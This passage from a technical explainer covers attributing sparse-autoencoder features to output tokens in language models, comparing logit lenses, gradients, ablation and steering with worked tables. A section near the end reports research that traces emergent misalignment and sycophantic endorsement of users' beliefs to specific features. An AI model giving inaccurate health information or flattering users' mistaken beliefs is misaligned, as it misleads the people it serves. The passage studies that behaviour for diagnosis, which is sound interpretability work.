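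- Cosine similarity measures how close the embeddings of the ten top tokens are.
- Top-100 entropy, introduced earlier, has to be low, which means that a few tokens dominate.

None of these measures has a natural cut-off, so Liu and Deng set each threshold at the median for one layer about two thirds of the way through the model and used the same values at every other layer.

On average across layers, 24.0% of features passed in Gemma-2-2B and 25.6% in Gemma-2-9B. The rate was high in the first layers, fell towards the middle and rose again near the end. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rate started near zero and rose to over 50% at the last layer.

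These rates are relative to the chosen layer, where half the features pass each criterion because the thresholds are set at the median. If the criteria were independent, 12.5% of that layer's features would pass all three, and if they always agreed, 50% would. Moving the thresholds to the 25th percentile raises the average for Gemma-2-9B to 50.5%, and moving them to the 75th lowers it to 10.0%. So the study doesn't show that a quarter of the features in Gemma-2 are meaningful. The pattern across layers is much more reliable, since the ranking of layers hardly changed across that range of thresholds.

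The spelling criterion also favours features that promote variants of one word, so a feature that promotes boys' names could fail even if it is easy to describe. Liu and Deng compared their labels with the judgements of Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which saw only the top five tokens, and found high agreement, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.83 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But they used only features that passed all three criteria or failed all three, which left out the borderline cases.

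The difference between the models probably comes from their embeddings. Gemma-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so the current token can appear at the top of a feature's list. This should happen most in early layers, where the residual stream still consists largely of that token's embedding. Llama-3.1-8B uses separate matrices, so a feature that responds only to the current token gives no readable list.

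Liu and Deng checked this by multiplying each encoder vector by the embedding matrix to find the tokens a feature detects. In Llama, the input-side pass rate was very high in the first layers and negligible after the first third of the model. In Gemma, it formed a U across layers, much like the output-side rate. The two models differ in more than their embeddings, so this comparison can't isolate the cause. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) reports a result that also fits the explanation. Among 3.9 million features from six models, those that activate on a single vocabulary item were concentrated in the earliest layers (layer 0 in GPT-2 Small and layers 0 to 4 in Gemma).

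An early Gemma feature that promotes the current token does directly raise that token's logit, but the current token is seldom the next one, so the rest of the model usually has to outweigh this effect. Liu and Deng found that removing semantic features changes the logit of their top token at every depth tested, but they recorded only the size of the change, not its sign.

### Averaging over the later layers

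Several methods replace the direct path with an estimate of everything that follows, and still give one list of tokens per feature.

The tuned lens's map for each layer has a matrix and a constant vector. Lee and colleagues applied these maps to single features and compared the results with a steering test. They fixed each feature at several activations on 100 neutral openings, such as "Findings show that", and recorded the 25 tokens that rose furthest in the model's ranking. A method's score is the share of those tokens that are in its own top 25. On GPT-2 Small, plain logit weights scored 12.6% and the tuned lens scored 12.0%. The tuned lens gave no clear improvement on the other models either.

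The maps themselves worked well on whole residual streams, where they brought the predictions 42% to 79% closer to the model's output than the logit lens did. Lee and colleagues suggest that a single feature is too different from the dense streams on which the maps were fitted. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, points to another reason. In the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's matrix was almost the identity, and nearly all of the lens's advantage came from its constant term. If smaller models behave the same way, applying a tuned lens to an early feature gives roughly the feature's ordinary logit weights plus an offset that is the same for every feature.

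Query Lens, the method of Lee and colleagues, uses the full product of Jacobians instead. Automatic differentiation can carry one vector through the later layers in a single pass, so the method doesn't need to list the paths or build the matrices. The Jacobians depend on the text, so the researchers computed them on a sample of about 33,000 tokens. For GPT-2 Small, three separate samples gave largely the same top tokens.

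The gains in the steering test were consistent but modest. The score rose from 12.6% to 15.2% on GPT-2 Small, which is less than one extra token out of 25, from 6.1% to 10.6% on Gemma-3-270M, and from 1.3% to 6.9% on transcoder features from Qwen-3-4B. The scores are low partly because a token already near the top of the ranking has little room to rise, so a feature gets no credit for making a likely token even likelier.

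The benefit depends on depth. Lee and colleagues compared three versions on Gemma-3-1B, which has 26 layers. The first-order version keeps the direct path and every path through exactly one later attention or MLP layer.

| Layer of the feature | Direct path only | First-order | All paths | Relative variance, all paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.0% | 4.6% | 4.6% | 0.89 |
| 13 | 3.8% | 7.2% | 7.2% | 0.71 |
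| 17 | 15.4% | 17.4% | 16.1% | 0.51 |
| 22 | 18.3% | 17.6% | 15.6% | 0.20 |

At layer 7, the plain projection finds an average of 0.25 of the 25 promoted tokens per feature, but near the output it outperforms both alternatives. A readable list from an early layer therefore needs much more supporting evidence than the same list from a late one.

The last column shows how much the estimated effect varies between contexts, where 0 means no variation and values near 1 mean the effect has almost no stable part. Long products of Jacobians vary more than sums. In a simplified case where the Jacobians are independent scalars with mean 0 and variance 0.1, the formula from Lee and colleagues gives the product 1.05 times the variance of the first-order sum for two layers and 8.3 times for 36. They treat this extra variance as a drawback of including more paths. But if a feature does different things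 in different texts, as in the running example, the variation is a real property of the model, and no single list of tokens can describe the feature's effect in all of them.

Query Lens can also run backwards, from the encoder vector to the token embeddings, to find the tokens that activate a feature. On GPT-2 Small, its list covered 39% of the activating tokens, while multiplying the encoder vector by the embedding matrix covered 8%. For a feature in the first few layers, this list is probably more informative than any estimate of the feature's output.

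The Jacobian lens, introduced in the July 2026 paper on Claude models, takes its average before it looks at any feature. For each layer it computes

J = average of ∂(final stream at position t′) / ∂(stream at position t), over t′ ≥ t

using 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens. Multiplying a feature's direction by J and then by W_U gives a list of tokens for every feature in the layer without further runs of the model. Setting J to the identity gives back the logit lens. The two agree closely in the last few layers, while in roughly the first third of the model the Jacobian lens's own lists are noisy and mostly unreadable.

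This lens's average includes later positions, so it measures what a direction tends to make the model output now or later. This makes it better at finding intermediate steps that the model doesn't write out. On questions that take several steps, removing its directions for these intermediate words changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the logit lens's directions. However, it predicted the next token less accurately than the logit lens through most of the network, so it is not a corrected set of logit weights. The comparisons used whole activations and word directions, so they don't show how well this lens describes individual autoencoder features.

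### Following the paths in one text

Attribution graphs and gradients explain one prediction at a time, rather than giving a single list of promoted tokens for each feature. Ameisen et al. freeze attention patterns and normalisation scales in their graphs, so each attention head becomes a fixed linear map, and an edge between two features is an exact sum over the paths that connect them without passing through a third. A feature's indirect effect appears as a chain of edges through other features, which shows how later layers used the feature.

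Because attention is held fixed, the graph leaves out the feature's influence on where the heads attend. A query specialist of the kind Liu and Deng describe could have hardly any edges and still determine which earlier word the model copies. The July 2026 paper tested the Jacobian lens with attention held fixed in the same way. Results barely changed, and removing the resulting directions sometimes had a larger effect than before. This is somewhat reassuring, but effects on attention may cancel out in an average over many texts and still be decisive in one of them.

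Gradient-based attribution multiplies a feature's activation by the gradient of a logit on the actual text. It includes every path, attention patterns among them, and one backward pass gives the attributions of all features in all layers to that logit. Its assumption is that the model stays linear between the feature's actual activation and zero. Suppose the later neuron in the running example has a threshold, so that it activates only when the feature's activation exceeds 1, and the feature is at 1.5. Before division by the scale, the results are

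| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | 9 | 3 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Activation × gradient | −6 | 0 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Total effect | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The direct effect ranks the tokens correctly but is too large, while the gradient has the wrong sign for three of the four tokens. The neuron is on at an activation of 1.5, so the gradient there includes its full influence, even though the neuron was off for the first two thirds of the range from zero. Averaging the gradient over the whole range fixes this. For A, the gradient is 6 up to an activation of 1 and −4 from there to 1.5, which averages to 2.67, and multiplying by 1.5 gives the correct effect of 4. In practice, researchers take the gradient at several activations between zero and the actual one, each of which requires a separate forward and backward pass.

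## Checking an attribution by ablation and steering

Logit weights, gradients and averaged Jacobians only estimate a feature's effect on the output. To measure the effect, a researcher has to change the feature's activation and run the model. Ablation sets the activation to zero and shows how much a prediction depended on the feature. Steering amplifies the feature and shows what it can make the model write.

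### Three ablations in order

A single ablation may not show why its result differs from the attribution. Three ablations, each holding less of the model fixed than the last, can locate the cause. The first keeps the later layers' outputs and the final normalisation scale at their values from the ordinary run. The second recomputes only the scale, and the third recomputes both.

In the running example, the feature has an activation of 1.5 at a position where the scale is 2. Suppose the model also has the later neuron described above, which fires once the feature's activation passes 1. At an activation of 1.5, the neuron adds (−2, 0, 0, 0) to the stream. The table shows how far each logit falls when we remove the feature.

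| | A | B | C | D | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted logit contribution | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | −0.75 | 3.0 |
| Ablation, scale and later layers frozen | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | −0.75 | 3.0 |
| Ablation, scale recomputed | 6.26 | 1.15 | 1.28 | −1.28 | 5.12 |
| Ablation, later layers respond too | 2.00 | 0.11 | 0.47 | −0.47 | 1.89 |

The first ablation has to match the prediction up to rounding, because it does the same calculation inside the model. If the two don't match, the code has an error. A mismatch by the same factor on every token suggests wrong units for the activation or a wrong divisor. A mismatch that varies between tokens suggests a missing matrix, gain or centring step, or a softcap on the logits. The program should subtract the feature at the autoencoder's site, so that the model applies W_out or W_O itself. This ablation can't detect a wrong direction or activation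 if the attribution uses the same wrong value.

A mismatch at the second step means that the feature changes the normalisation scale. The feature either contributes a large part of the residual stream's norm or acts mainly by changing the model's confidence, as entropy neurons do.

A mismatch at the third step means that later layers use the feature, erase it, or compensate for its absence (self-repair). Repeating the ablation while letting only one later layer respond at a time helps identify which layers are responsible.

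Without the second ablation, the later neuron would appear to cancel about a third of the feature's effect on the gap between A and B, since the prediction is 3.0 and the final result is 1.89. Compared with the 5.12 from the second ablation, it cancels almost two thirds. The change in scale hides part of this cancellation. The total change is the same whatever the order of the steps, but the split between the neuron and the scale is not. If the later neuron responds first, with the scale still frozen, the effect falls from 3.0 to 1.0, and recomputing the scale then raises it to 1.89.

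Two choices in how the feature is ablated can distort the comparison. Replacing the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction minus the feature also removes the reconstruction error, so the result combines the effects of both changes. Subtracting the feature from the original activations avoids this. In a model with several layers, removing the feature at every position also changes what later attention heads copy from earlier tokens, so an ablation meant to check the contribution at one position should change only that position.

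### Ablation and pinning in a one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues listed three ways in which logit weights could overstate how much a model uses a feature. The weights could be very small, the approximation of layer normalisation could be poor, or the feature could be active only where other features have already made its top tokens extremely unlikely.

The logit contributions alone show whether the weights are too small, and comparing the first ablation with the second shows whether the normalisation was poorly approximated. It is harder to notice when a feature promotes tokens that other features have already made very unlikely, because the feature raises their logits but barely changes their probabilities. An ablation should therefore record probabilities or the loss as well as logits.

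Bricken and colleagues' test covers all three problems. They ran their one-layer model up to the MLP layer, subtracted the feature's direction times its activation at every token of a passage, and completed the run. They then measured the change in each token's log-probability. In one short passage, the Arabic-script feature was active on every token. Removing it made every Arabic-script token less likely and the full stop more likely. The feature helped predict Arabic script at both high and intermediate activations, with larger effects at higher activations. The only tokens it made less likely were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts.

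Ablation can also explain an activation that looks like a mistake. A feature for DNA sequences fires on the apostrophe and hyphen in "5'-TCT", which aren't part of the sequence. When Bricken and colleagues removed the feature, the model predicted the following letters less well, so the activation on this punctuation was helping the model predict the sequence.

Like the helpfulness score, this test covers only the tokens that actually come next in the text. To see what the feature makes the model write, the researchers also pinned it, meaning they fixed its activation at a chosen value. They prompted the model with the numbers from 1 to 10, which it would normally continue with more numbers, and held the Arabic-script feature at its highest observed activation. The generated text matched their interpretation of the feature.

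Ablation shows that the model relies on the feature in ordinary text, while pinning shows that the feature can produce the expected output even where the feature would normally be off. Together they are strong evidence that this feature's logit weights describe a real effect. But the model has no layers after the MLP, so the third ablation in the sequence above would add nothing to the second, and the tests can't show how well logit weights predict the effects of ablations in deeper models.

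### Ablations in Gemma and Llama

Liu and Deng tested features from eight layers of Gemma-2-9B and eight layers of Llama-3.1-8B. At each layer they drew 100 features that passed all three of their criteria for coherent top tokens, leaving out those with unusually short decoder vectors. For each feature, they took the Neuronpedia passage that activates it most strongly and cut the passage off at the token where the activation peaks. They then removed the feature, recomputed the later layers, and measured the absolute change in the logit of the feature's top token.

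As a control, they removed another feature from the same layer that was active at the same position. It had to fail all three criteria and have a decoder vector within 5% of the same length. They found a suitable control for between 51 and 99 of the 100 features, depending on the layer. These are the results for five of the 16 layers:

| Model and layer | Pairs | Median change, coherent feature | Median change, control | Coherent feature had the larger effect |
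|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 5 | 89 | 1.36 | 0.04 | 92% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 93 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 97% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 40 | 83 | 7.13 | 0.03 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | 92 | 1.21 | 0.11 | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 30 | 51 | 4.64 | 0.09 | 88% |

Across all 16 layers, the coherent feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs. Median changes were 0.8 to 7.1 for coherent features and 0.02 to 0.13 for controls. Removing a coherent feature also changed the whole next-token distribution more, with a median Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.02 to 0.38, compared with at most 0.005 for controls.

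This is good evidence that features with coherent top tokens can affect those tokens even when many layers follow. The contrast with the controls is less informative than it looks, because the comparison scores both features in a pair only by their effect on the coherent feature's top token, and there is no particular reason to expect the control to change that token. A fairer comparison would measure the control's effect on its own top token.

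The controls may also have been much less active than the coherent features, because a coherent feature is tested in the passage that activates it most, while its control only has to be active there. Removing a feature subtracts its activation times its decoder vector, but the described procedure matches only the vector's length. In Gemma, even that matching may have had no effect, since *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* found no variation in decoder length among 300 features of a Gemma-2-2B dictionary from the same collection.

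The smallest control effects may be partly rounding error. Gemma's control medians include 0.0156 and 0.0312, which are 1/64 and 1/32 to the precision given. Such fractions would be likely if the program stored logits as 16-bit numbers. Rounding error would affect the ratio between the two groups but would hardly change the large effects of the coherent features.

About three quarters of the features in Gemma-2-9B fail at least one of the selection criteria, and the study includes such features only as controls. Passages with maximal activation also don't show what a feature does at ordinary strength. At a tenth of the maximal activation, the direct effect on the logits would be roughly a tenth as large, but the indirect effect could change less predictably.

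Liu and Deng also did not compare the measured change with the predicted contribution. They recorded absolute values, so a feature would count as a success even if removing it raised its top token's logit. A stricter test would take random features at random levels of activation and plot the signed change in each logit against activation × logit weight ÷ scale. If direct attribution were accurate, the points would lie near a line with a slope of one.

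### Whether top tokens predict steering

A coherent list of top tokens is a poor guide to a feature's steering effect unless a test on the model confirms it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* describes two features of Gemma-2-2B with equally clear lists. One, at layer 8, has top tokens that are all forms of "primary". Amplifying it strongly made the model write "school" over and over, as though the previous word had been "primary". The other, at layer 22, has forms of "hair" as its top tokens. With moderate steering, the model continued "She saw" with a girl with messy hair in a crowd.

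The logit weights identify the word connected with each feature but don't show how later layers use it. In the first case, the model seems to treat "primary" as the current word and predict what follows it. Some features do both. One at layer 18 has "contact" at the top of its list, but steering makes the model write "lenses", which is further down the list.

The paper's output score separates these cases with one extra run of the model. The researchers start from the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the feature's activation by ten times the largest feature activation on the prompt. They then take whichever of the feature's 20 top tokens the steered model ranks highest. The score is that token's probability, reduced slightly if the token ranks low in the vocabulary, minus the same quantity without steering. The "primary" feature scores 0.000005 and the "hair" feature scores 0.81.

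In a random sample of 100 features per layer from Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, output scores were close to zero in the first half of the network and much higher in the last third. This agrees with the evidence that the direct path matters more near the output.

The researchers then steered the features on 50 openings and counted how many of a feature's 20 top tokens appeared in continuations of up to 20 tokens. Without filtering, the average was 0.5 to 0.6 per text. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised it to 1.1 to 1.4, while keeping random subsets of the same size did not improve it significantly. Depth explains part of the gain, since later layers alone averaged about 0.8 before filtering. The rest of the gain suggests that two late-layer features with similarly clear top-token lists can differ in how well they steer.

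This comparison is partly circular, because the output score and the measure of success both depend on the same top tokens. AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, gives a more independent test. It scores the generated text on whether it contains the intended concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction, then takes the harmonic mean of the three scores.

| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
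|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder steering, AxBench's original result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| New run without filtering | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| New run, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Prompting, AxBench's original result | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The paper reports a two- to threefold improvement from comparing the filtered features with AxBench's original result. Its own run without filtering also scored higher than the original, perhaps because of different instructions or variation in the language model that graded the texts. Compared with that run, filtering improves the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The output score is still useful for choosing features, but prompting works much better than steering with or without filtering.

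### Predicting side effects from logit weights

Logit weights might predict how cleanly a feature steers even when they don't predict the resulting text. Pre-Intervention Prediction tested this on 300 features in each of four models. The experiment added each feature's decoder vector to the residual stream at the last token, then measured stability and collateral. Stability is the average cosine similarity between each text's logit change and the mean change across texts. Collateral is the number of features in a later layer whose activation changes by more than 0.05.

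Features with a longer vector of logit weights tended to disturb more later features, with a rank correlation of 0.39 in Pythia-70M and 0.46 in Llama-3.1-8B. Stronger steering may explain part of the correlation in Llama, because the decoder vectors there vary in length and the experiment added each one with a coefficient of 1. The decoder vectors in the Pythia dictionary all have the same length, so this explanation doesn't apply to them.

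The study also fitted a regression using only statistics of the logit weights and tested it on held-out features. Its predictions of collateral had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the measured values in Pythia, but only 0.06 in GPT-2 Small and −0.04 in Gemma-2-2B. For signed stability, the correlations were more similar across the three models, at 0.43, 0.33 and 0.38 respectively.

The researcher used these statistics to pick features that should steer cleanly and features that shouldn't, then steered both groups on new texts. In Pythia, the first group was more stable (0.864 against 0.807) but had no less collateral relative to its effect on the logits. In Llama, neither difference was statistically significant. Adding information about decoder vectors, encoder vectors and features that fire together clearly reduced collateral in Llama, so the logit weights alone lacked information useful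 for choosing features.

The contrast between the models may arise because the experiment steered Pythia with one block left before the output and Llama with 15. Average stability was above 0.8 in the Pythia groups but only about 0.2 in the Llama groups. Steering the same Llama feature therefore changed the logits in quite different directions in different texts, which no single set of logit weights can describe. However, the models and their autoencoders also differ in other ways, and the study didn't vary depth on its own.

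### Latent attribution at OpenAI

Gradient attribution can select the features worth steering, and their top tokens can then suggest what each one does. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) used this combination at OpenAI to study a model that had learned to give inaccurate health information. The training had also made the model misbehave on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment.

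They collected 35 pairs of completions, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer to the same prompt. For each feature and each token of the prompt, they estimated how much the loss on an answer would rise if the feature returned to its average level:

estimated rise in loss = −(g · d)((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the activation vector at a middle layer, ā is its average over many prompts, d is the feature's decoder direction and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to a. A large positive value means the feature was unusually strong and made the answer more likely. The researchers averaged the estimates over the prompt, subtracted the aligned answer's value from the misaligned answer's, and kept the 100 features with the largest differences. Measuring the changes directly would take a separate run for each feature, and their autoencoders typically have 2 million features.

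For many of the selected features, the nearest unembedding vectors belonged to words such as "outrage", "murdering" and "fraudulent". The researchers ranked tokens by cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the unembedding vectors, so the order can differ from a ranking by logit weight. They then suppressed each feature in the misaligned model or amplified it in a separate aligned model, and had GPT-5 grade the answers. More of these 100 features changed the behaviour than in a second group of 100, chosen because their activations differed most between the two models.

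A second experiment used 148 pairs of answers from a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. The same feature ranked first in both experiments. Amplifying it increased misaligned answers by 53% and undesirable endorsements by 40%, more than amplifying any other feature tested. The tokens it promotes most include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", and steering with it produced provocative and aggressive text. The passages that activate it most strongly are political arguments, so here the promoted tokens were a better guide to the effect of steering than the activating passages were.

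The top tokens gave only a hypothesis about each feature's effect, and steering tested whether the feature could change the behaviour. The gradient estimate also needs such a test, because it treats the model as linear. The formula also uses the projection a · d instead of the autoencoder's activation. If two features' directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3, an activation of 10 on one feature adds 3 to the other's projection, even if the other is off.

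Dupre la Tour and Mossing distinguish attribution from the gradient alone. A feature with a large gradient could make an answer more likely, but a feature with a large attribution must also be unusually active on the prompt. Steering tests only whether a feature could make the answer more likely. To check that the feature contributed to a particular answer, a researcher has to remove it on that prompt and measure how the answer's probability changes.

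### What a published attribution should state

Readers can't interpret or reproduce a logit attribution without knowing how the researcher computed it. The table gives the necessary details for the running example:

| Detail | Running example |
|---|---|
| Autoencoder site | MLP activations, with directions of length 1 |
| Normalisation | LayerNorm with centring, a gain of 1 and the scale frozen at 2 |
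| Zero point | The logit weight of token B |
| Token filter | None |
| Activation | 1.5, at one position |
| Ablation | Activation set to zero at that position. The gap between A and B falls by 3.0 with everything else frozen, 5.12 with the scale recomputed and 1.89 with later layers responding |

The ablation entry should specify whether the researcher replaced the activation with zero or with its average, since the two can give different results. If a paper presents a list of top tokens as a general description of a feature, the activations and ablation results should come from a sample of texts that covers the feature's whole range of activation, not from a single position. The researcher should also explain how they chose the texts.
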